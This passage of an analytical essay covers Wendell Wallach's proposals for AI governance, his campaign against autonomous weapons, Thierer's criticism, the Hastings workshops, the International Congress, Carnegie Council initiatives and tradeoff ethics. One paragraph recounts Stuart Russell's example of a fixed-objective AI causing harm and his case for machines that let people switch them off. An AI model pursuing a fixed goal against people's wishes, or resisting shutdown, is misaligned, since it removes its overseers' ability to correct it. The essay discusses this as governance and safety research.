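Wallach and Marchant later extended the plan beyond the United States. Their conference paper *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (2018) proposed a global committee for AI and robotics, alongside national or regional committees. They argued that only an international body could deal with autonomous weapons, but that countries could write their own rules for self-driving cars. Poorer countries that could not develop standards themselves might adopt the best practices the global committee identified.

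They called this approach agile governance. It relies on tools that can be adjusted quickly, mainly soft law, and reserves binding law for serious gaps. In a Geneva talk reported in Digital Watch's *How to keep AI from slipping beyond our control* (2018), Wallach said treaties and laws should mostly set the outer boundaries. In a journal article, *Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics* (2019), Wallach and Marchant warned that traditional regulators would predictably have no suitable rules ready when new applications began to affect society.

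In 2016, Wallach started a project to get the global committee going. He and Marchant call the project a pilot in their 2018 paper, where they also propose a congress to agree on guidelines for algorithms whose workings nobody can fully explain. The proposed congress became the International Congress for the Governance of AI.

Nobody seems to have set up a governance coordination committee like the one Marchant and Wallach described. In 2015 they wrote that no such body existed. Four years later Wallach told Perry that people always called it a great idea and said "Somebody should do that", but that "it wasn't being taken up". The closest it came to success was when a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, which he had advised, recommended a similar "network of networks". By then he counted more than 53 lists of principles for AI, which made coordination more useful but also meant that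 many more organisations had their own roles to protect.

### Autonomous weapons

Wallach wanted governments to forbid machines that select and kill people without a human directly involved in the decision, rather than leave such machines to soft law. At the 2015 book launch he suggested treating such killing as *malum in se* (Latin for "evil in itself"), as people now treat slavery after accepting it for thousands of years.

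A member of the audience asked how this fitted with a book on teaching robots right from wrong. Wallach answered by discussing the roboticist Ron Arkin, who believed he could program robots to follow the laws of war more faithfully than soldiers do. Wallach thought this "a little naïve" except in very tightly constrained circumstances, because nobody knew how to build a robot that could reliably tell a fighter from a civilian.

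At the February 2016 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), he made three recommendations, which his abstract, AAAS's *Robot Morals and Human Ethics*, lists:

- direct 10% of research funding for AI and robotics towards studying, managing and adapting to the effects of intelligent machines on society;
- create a governance coordination committee for AI and robotics;
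- issue a presidential order declaring that, in the view of the United States, lethal autonomous weapons violate existing international humanitarian law.

The 10% would have been far more than the 0.3% of its budget that, by Wallach's account, the US nanotechnology programme had spent on ethical, legal and social research. In The Fiscal Times' *Three Steps the U.S. Can Take to Stop Killer Robots*, he told a Defense One reporter that he imagined the committee as a mixture of government, military, business and public representatives.

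The presidential order would be faster because it would not need a new treaty, but a later president could cancel it. Wallach pointed out this weakness in 2024 when he discussed the Biden administration's AI initiatives.

Two months after the AAAS meeting, on 12 April 2016, he spoke at the United Nations in Geneva to government delegates discussing these weapons. The official programme, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2016), lists him on a panel about defining them. In his testimony, *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wallach (2016) addressed the contention that such weapons will occasionally behave unexpectedly, and so may break the laws of war even when the people who deploy them don't intend it. Engineers have traditionally judged weapons by their reliability. His earlier discussion of Three Mile Island suggests why that may not be enough, since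 a system can pass every test and still fail in a combination of circumstances that nobody thought to test.

Wallach's view of a treaty is less clear. At the book launch he doubted that traditional arms control could work, because the difference between an autonomous weapon and an ordinary one might be a few lines of code, or a switch someone adds after the inspectors leave. Eight months later, in Shelton's *Shaping tomorrow's smart machines* (2016), he warned that the chance to restrict the weapons would be lost without an international ban soon. He may have come to value a ban more for the moral rule it would state than for the inspections it would allow. According to Green's *How to Control AI*, he told an audience at Santa Clara University in 2018 that governments should make the clear cases morally unacceptable as well as illegal.

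In December 2016 the countries in the Geneva talks agreed to replace their informal meetings with a formal group of government experts (Abramson, 2017, *Talks to Explore 'Killer Robots' Ban*). Wallach was one of many experts who had addressed them, and nothing indicates that his testimony was decisive. In 2019 he told Perry that most of the world understood autonomous weapons were a bad idea, but that governments were pursuing them anyway.

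### Adam Thierer and permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who believes that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking permission, wrote the most detailed criticism of the book. In his review on the Technology Liberation Front blog, *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics* (2016), he called the book by far the most thoughtful of the recent books critical of technology. But he complained that Wallach asks hundreds of questions, answers few of them, and gives no test for when a government should use binding law.

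Thierer also thought Wallach had offered little evidence that the pace of innovation was making people's lives worse. He argued that slowing innovation does harm too, and that society learns what a technology does mainly by trial and error. In his 2024 preface, Wallach credited the rapid development of mRNA vaccines with preventing countless deaths from COVID-19, an example that helps Thierer's case.

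Thierer wrote that precaution makes sense when the harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. This test is clearer than anything in Wallach's book, but it leaves out the cases that worried Wallach most. An accident like Three Mile Island is improbable on any given day, and a slow loss of jobs is neither immediate nor physical. The two men disagree less about how much risk to accept than about whether people can learn from a mistake before it becomes too large to undo.

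Thierer liked the preference for soft law and did not oppose the committees, but he doubted they would add much. Federal agencies were already bringing companies and campaigners together to write codes for drones and facial recognition. He asked how anyone would know which committee was the definitive one, and what would stop a technology's fiercest opponents, or its largest companies, from taking over that committee. He also asked what penalty a company would face for ignoring the committee's guidelines or moving abroad.

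Wallach and Thierer were due to discuss their books in Washington on 3 May 2016. Wallach had already debated a similar opponent, Rob Atkinson, the president of a technology think tank, in July 2015 at ITIF's *technology problem solver or dangerous master* (2015). He does not seem to have published a reply to Thierer, so his answer has to come from what he said elsewhere. He told the Carnegie Council in 2021 that whenever legislators try to rein in a technology, someone tells them that they don't understand it and will undermine innovation. He thought people should put brakes on any system they cannot understand or control, so that they can hold whoever deployed it accountable. This explains why Wallach distrusted the objection, but it does not provide the test Thierer asked for.

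### Can soft law bind powerful companies?

In their 2018 paper, Wallach and Marchant answer Thierer's question about penalties by listing several indirect ways to enforce soft law. If a company publicly promises to follow a code and then breaks it, the US Federal Trade Commission can act against the company for deceiving consumers. A court can use an industry standard to decide whether a company took reasonable care. Insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore the rules, and governments and large firms can refuse to buy from them. Funders and journals can turn away researchers who ignore the rules.

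These methods work best on companies that depend on others. A small robot maker needs insurance and customers, so it would probably comply. A very large AI developer can cover its own losses and doesn't need a journal to publish its research. It can also avoid action by the trade commission by making no promises, or only vague ones. Lawsuits are a stronger threat, but they usually come after the harm.

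The committee's bargaining tool is also weak here, because it works only if companies believe that the legislature will pass a stricter law when they refuse to cooperate. In 2024 Wallach said that industry was able to confuse American legislators and "buy them off", and that it looked likely to gain control over what gets regulated. If he was right, the largest companies had little reason to fear a stricter law.

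Marchant had given reasons to expect little binding law in any case. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, he observed that many of AI's risks fell outside every agency's jurisdiction, and that governments competing with each other were reluctant to hold back their own industries. The European Union nevertheless passed a comprehensive AI law in 2024. The US Congress had not done so by December 2026, but members had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer describes in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Marchant and Wallach wanted a coordinator without that power, which would first try every alternative to binding law.

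The calls in late 2026 to pace AI sound closer to Wallach, though nothing shows that he influenced them. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Wallach never gave a figure for his "humanly manageable pace". But Amodei was writing about how fast laboratories develop AI, and Wallach mainly about how fast everyone else adopts it. A laboratory could observe the full wait and still release models faster than a school or a court could decide what to do with them.

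## What did he do at the Hastings Center and the Carnegie Council?

The Hastings Center is an independent bioethics institute in Garrison, New York, whose researchers have studied ethical problems in medicine, science and technology since 1969. The Hastings Center (2015) announced on 17 February that Wallach had become a senior advisor, four months before *A Dangerous Master* came out. He kept his position at Yale. Within months he had used his new title to win a grant.

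The idea for the project came from a meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had gathered leading AI researchers to discuss whether very advanced AI would be safe. Wallach was one of the few guests from outside their field. He noticed that hardly anyone there worked on machine ethics, engineering ethics or accidents in complex systems, although people in those fields had been thinking about machine safety for years. He recalled in a Carnegie Council panel discussion, *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), that he first discussed a remedy with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

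Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for AI safety research, which helped pay for 37 projects. One was Wallach's "Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics". Its recommended grant was $180,000, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Wendell Wallach* (2016). Wallach chaired the project with Russell, Gary Marchant and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell.

### Three workshops

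The money paid for three workshops of 20 to 25 people each. Kumar dates the first to 24–26 April 2016, but *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, the project's 2018 report by Wallach, Gomes and colleagues, dates the series from autumn 2015. Kumar is probably right, since she gives exact days, and the project may have started in autumn 2015.

About 50 people took part in the project, including the philosopher Shannon Vallor, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Facebook's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics. Ron Arkin also took part, although Wallach had called his hopes for law-abiding military robots a little naive.

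The second workshop, in autumn 2016, brought machine ethics together with value alignment, the attempt to give AI systems goals that match human values. People in machine ethics mostly wanted to give existing machines some moral sensitivity, while many researchers in value alignment were more worried about future machines smarter than people. Wallach told Kumar that philosophers and social scientists tended to exaggerate the difficulties and computer scientists to underestimate them.

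Russell explained his approach at the 2018 panel. Engineers normally give a machine a fixed objective, but a very capable machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible might give everyone tumours to run more trials. Russell would instead have the machine pursue what people want while remaining unsure what that is. If someone shouts at it to stop, it learns that it was about to do something people dislike, so it has a reason to let them switch it off. The philosophers at the workshops warned that adding up everyone's preferences, which most AI researchers thought was the obvious next step, leads to strange results. For example, someone overjoyed by a cup of tea and devastated by drizzle would have a claim on most of the world's resources.

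### The recommendations of 2018

Wallach and colleagues ended the report with three recommendations. In the first, they asked companies, governments, international bodies and laboratories to hold an International Congress for the Governance of AI by November 2019. The Congress would set up a new international body, a global version of the governance coordination committee, to monitor AI and look for gaps in oversight.

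They also asked universities to train people who know AI, social science and ethics, and asked foundations and governments to fund research centres where such people could work. They wanted funders to back as many approaches to value alignment as possible. That is reasonable when nobody knows which approach will succeed, but funders eventually have to decide which ones to drop, and the report gives them little help with that.

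The last recommendation was to study the effects of AI one industry at a time, starting with health care. Most groups were organising their work by topic, such as fairness or jobs, across all industries. Wallach and colleagues thought that a study of health care alone would be more likely to include nurses, patients and hospital administrators, and would find problems that general studies miss. At the panel, Wallach gave the example of pooling everyone's medical records, which might let researchers solve some hard problems in medicine but might also violate people's rights.

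In their report, the organisers credit their own workshops with "a seminal role" in creating a worldwide network of people who work on AI safety and ethics, which they count as the project's major output. The best evidence for this comes from Russell, who said at the panel that his research centre at Berkeley was partly a result of the workshops, because some participants had connections to foundations that then supported it. Selman called the workshops "a big factor" in making AI researchers think about the consequences of their work. But both men had chaired the project. Rossi, who had not, said the community had started some years earlier and came together in Puerto Rico, and she described the workshops as one of several things that helped.

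Some of the report's examples are weaker evidence of the workshops' influence. John Havens, who ran a large ethics programme at the engineering society IEEE, learned a lot at the first workshop, but IEEE had already appointed him by then. Nate Soares, another participant, ran an institute that had been working on the dangers of advanced AI for over a decade. The workshops probably introduced many people to each other and helped at least one important centre get started, which is a good return on $180,000, but they did not found the field. Wallach and colleagues concede elsewhere in the report that nobody can measure the workshops' influence.

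### The International Congress

Wallach organised the Congress with Jim Clark, the founder of the World Technology Network, which had given Wallach an award for ethics in 2014. About 70 people came to a planning meeting in New York in September 2018. Wallach could also promote the plan through the World Economic Forum. The Forum had made him co-chair of its council on technology, values and policy for 2016–2018 and then a member of its AI Council, according to a speaker biography from NeurIPS, an AI conference.

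GoodAI's *Report from the Expert Workshop on International Governance of AI* (2020) records that the organisers missed the November 2019 deadline and settled on 16–18 April 2020 at the National Museum in Prague. Six weeks before the event was due to open, the pandemic forced them to cancel it. They held two online sessions in the spring of 2021 instead.

At the first session, the Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021), Wallach said that calling the event a congress had never implied "legislative authority". The aim was to get the many groups working on AI governance to cooperate. He also complained of "patronizing inclusivity", in which powerful people choose who speaks for everyone else. One suggested remedy was for communities to elect their own representatives to international bodies. The second session, the Carnegie Council's *Meaningful Inclusivity in Governing the AI Revolution*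 (2021), took up that problem.

The main result was a proposal for a Global Governance Network for AI, which 20 to 25 experts, some from Microsoft and Google, had worked out at Stanford. According to the organisers' website, ICGAI, any new body would probably have no enforcement power at first. The Congress did not set up the network. Wallach regretted that people could only give presentations online, when they had meant to argue in person. Even without the pandemic, meeting in Prague might not have produced the network, because the participants would still have needed governments or donors to pay for it.

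By 2021 the UN Secretary-General was proposing an advisory body on AI. Wallach thought it looked very similar to the network, but left open whether the UN could make it work or whether someone would have to build another body alongside it.

### The AI and Equality Initiative

The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, which hosted the online Congress, is a nonpartisan educational organisation in New York that is more than a century old. Wallach was already a senior fellow when he spoke at its *Agile Global Governance* (2020) webinar in May 2020, and he later held its Carnegie-Uehiro fellowship. In 2020 he and Anja Kaspersen founded the AI and Equality Initiative there, which he co-directed until 2024.

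Kaspersen had come to all three Hastings workshops, first while working for the World Economic Forum, then for the Red Cross, and finally as the UN's director of disarmament affairs in Geneva. She knew the institutions that Wallach had mostly addressed from outside.

Much of the initiative's output was podcasts in which the two of them interviewed researchers, campaigners and officials. Wallach's guests included Shannon Vallor in 2022 and, in May 2024, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, who discussed AI safety in China.

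The initiative's most detailed proposals came out of workshops it held with IEEE in June 2023, at UNESCO in Paris and at the ITU in Geneva. The Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) has five parts:

- a neutral technical organisation to work out which laws, standards and practices have the widest acceptance;
- a Global AI Observatory to report on AI systems in use and keep registries of them;
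- a body with limited powers to enforce global standards;
- methods for certifying AI systems, which the companies that make them would not be allowed to apply themselves;
- free technical tools for checking and auditing systems.

The observatory would keep four registries: harmful incidents, new and expected uses of AI, each system's history (including its tests and updates), and the origins of each system's data and code. If a country without its own testing laboratory were offered a program that reads chest X-rays, its health ministry could look up how the program had performed elsewhere, whether any hospital had reported missed tumours, and what had changed since the last test. The program might also have a "technology passport" that independent experts would stamp each time they checked the program.

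The ministry would learn this only if companies and hospitals reported truthfully, and a company has good reasons to keep quiet about missed tumours. This is probably why the framework includes some enforcement power, which the committee that Marchant and Wallach proposed in 2015 lacked. Wallach and Kaspersen admitted in the Carnegie Council's *Achieving an International Framework for the Governance of AI* (2023) that their plan "begs countless questions", including how to keep such a body neutral.

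In September 2023 they sent the framework to the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, who was collecting ideas for the advisory body. In their submission, the Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023), Wallach, Kaspersen and the computer scientist Anka Reuel argued that AI governance would have to rely heavily on soft law until governments agreed on binding rules. Kaspersen wrote a section on "middleware", meaning temporary arrangements that would connect existing efforts until states could sign a treaty. Others, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), gave the fullest account of the observatory in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*. They modelled it on the UN's climate science panel but wanted it to be much faster.

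### What the UN built

The advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue in 2024, and the UN General Assembly created both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and reports every year. ICC (2025), the international business federation, commented on a negotiating draft under which the panel would independently assess AI's opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts, quickly enough to keep up with the field. The Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* describes what appear to be the panel's first findings, which cover seven areas from technical trends to human rights.

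This is fairly close to the observatory's annual report. Mulgan and colleagues also wanted the observatory to focus on facts and leave decisions to governments, as the panel does. But the panel keeps no registry of AI systems or incidents, and it cannot certify a system or punish anyone. The health ministry in the example could read about medical AI in general, but not about the program it was offered.

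The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is closer to what Wallach wanted from the Congress and has the advantage that governments agreed to hold it, but it may share the Congress's main weakness. In January 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) was still suggesting what the Dialogue should discuss and how it could lead to action. CFG, a European think tank, told the UN that the first meeting would succeed only if it produced a shared statement of the problem, a working method and a structure for following up.

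It is unclear whether Wallach deserves credit for any of this. Amandeep Singh Gill, the technology envoy who received the 2023 submission, had taken part in the Hastings project, but he received many submissions, and many people were calling for a climate-style panel on AI by 2023. Wallach had said in 2021 that such ideas evolve as people borrow from one another, and that this is forgotten when institutions compete to have been first.

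### Who gains from automation

In the 2021 Carnegie Council interview, Kaspersen asked Wallach whether AI would make societies more or less equal. He answered that AI was already making inequality worse and that AI ethics was doing almost nothing about it. One company tends to dominate a digital market, as in search. For decades, a growing share of productivity gains had gone to owners of capital, and by one estimate the richest 10% of Americans held 84% of all financial assets. He argued that when a robot takes over a job, all further gains from that job go to the owners.

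Suppose a warehouse pays ten packers $40,000 a year each and replaces them with robots that cost $250,000 a year. The owner saves $150,000 a year. An ethics board might make sure that the robots are safe and that the software treats every customer fairly, but the owner would still keep the $150,000. Wallach thought AI ethics and "AI for Good" projects were well meant but weak compared with this trend. At the Congress he added that they could distract people from it and help companies look virtuous.

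"None" is too strong. If other warehouses also buy robots, competition may force the owners to cut prices, which would pass some of the saving on to customers. The technicians who maintain the robots may earn more than the packers did. Governments can also tax the gain and spend the revenue on the people who lost their jobs. Wallach's argument works best where one company dominates, because that company has little reason to lower its prices. He had said that digital markets tend to be dominated by one company.

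His own initiative is open to a similar criticism. It had "equality" in its name, but its main proposals in 2023 were about standards, incidents and safety. Mulgan and colleagues wanted the observatory to study the effects of AI on jobs, which would have shown who was losing money but would not have compensated them.

### What machines can understand

In the same interview, Wallach named four things that AI was very bad at: awareness of its situation, common sense, emotional intelligence and semantic understanding, which means grasping what words stand for as well as manipulating them. He doubted that existing approaches would produce these abilities. He said nobody knew when machines would have them, and expected people to keep an advantage in some forms of intelligence for "the next few decades, if not much longer".

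Later systems have made much of this out of date. He described the AI of 2021 as a set of programs built for single purposes, such as winning at Go, but one model can now write software, prove theorems and explain a joke. A philosopher can still maintain that such a model only manipulates symbols, but that claim now predicts few things the model will fail to do. Wallach's reason for doubt, that computers are "largely logical platforms", was already out of date in 2021, since the Hastings report had described how neural networks learn from data.

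His point about awareness of a situation is harder to dismiss, because a model that describes a situation well when asked may still miss part of it while working on a task. On emotional intelligence, current models are good at recognising anger or grief in what people write, but that doesn't show whether they feel anything.

### The silent ethic and tradeoff ethics

Wallach's silent ethic grew out of his years of meditation. He believes that noticing which choice leaves the mind quieter is a guide to right action. Suppose a nurse sees a colleague give the wrong dose. When she imagines saying nothing, she keeps making excuses, telling herself that the patient seems fine and that someone else will notice. When she imagines reporting it, she may be afraid of the row that will follow, but she stops arguing with herself. On Wallach's view, that is a reason to report it.

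But a mind can be quiet for bad reasons. Someone who has never thought about the people he harms may sleep well. A doctor who has to choose between two patients may lie awake even after choosing correctly. The end of Wallach's story about being stranded at a school one night when he was 14 illustrates this. His mother arrived in her nightgown, furious, and he got quietly into the back seat. "It didn't matter to me," he told Kaspersen. "I was safe." He was calm, but he gave no sign of noticing that she was upset.

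The silent ethic also offers little help to a group, because members of a hospital board can all have quiet minds and still disagree. For public decisions, Wallach has proposed what he calls tradeoff ethics. He told Vallor in a podcast from the Carnegie Council (2022) that existing ethical philosophy was inadequate for the problems AI raises. In May 2022, he and the Council's president, Joel Rosenthal, set out tradeoff ethics as an alternative in the Carnegie Council's *Ethics As We Know it is Gone. It's Time for Ethics Re-envisioned*.

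Rosenthal and Wallach compare moral choices to trade-offs in engineering. An eggshell protects what is inside it but breaks if struck in the wrong place, and very strong metals tend to be brittle. Similarly, they argue, any moral choice that serves one value well will damage another. They conclude that people should stop looking for a perfect answer, compare the harms and benefits of each option, choose one, and then do something about the harm it causes. The last step is the most useful. For example, a hospital that pools its patients' records for research would still owe those patients something for putting their privacy at risk, such as strict limits on access and compensation after a leak.

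Rosenthal and Wallach do not say how to weigh one value against another, and they reject the idea that ethical theories should become algorithms for finding the right answer. Others have proposed methods, such as the algorithm for trade-off problems in *Recognize Everyone's Interests*. Without such a method, a company can call any harm a trade-off, promise to reduce it and carry on, which is the kind of ethics washing that Rosenthal and Wallach condemn.

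A more serious objection is that some things should not be traded off. Rosenthal and Wallach criticise moral crusades, such as the Salem witch trials, in which people identify an evil and set out to eradicate it. But the abolition of slavery followed the same pattern. In 2015, Wallach himself had compared killing by autonomous weapons to slavery and called for people to treat such killing as evil in itself. He seems to want tradeoffs for most technologies and an absolute rule for a few, but tradeoff ethics provides no way to decide which technologies need the absolute rule.

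### 2025 and 2026

Wallach was still promoting tradeoff ethics in July 2024, on Machine Ethics' *An ethos for the future with Wendell Wallach*. After he left the Carnegie Council that year, he worked mainly through talks and interviews. In June 2025 he discussed the benefits and dangers of technology on London Futurists' *The double-edged sword of technology, with Wendell Wallach*. Adam Ford interviewed him in April 2026.

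In March 2026 the UN Library & Archives Geneva released *A Dangerous Master Revisited*, excerpts from a long conversation with Wallach. He argued that technology urgently needed oversight to bring it into line with the interests of people and the environment. He also discussed what AI governance could learn from bioethics. Bioethicists have had some success in getting hospitals and laboratories to accept outside review, partly because those institutions depend on public money and professional licences, which AI companies rely on less.
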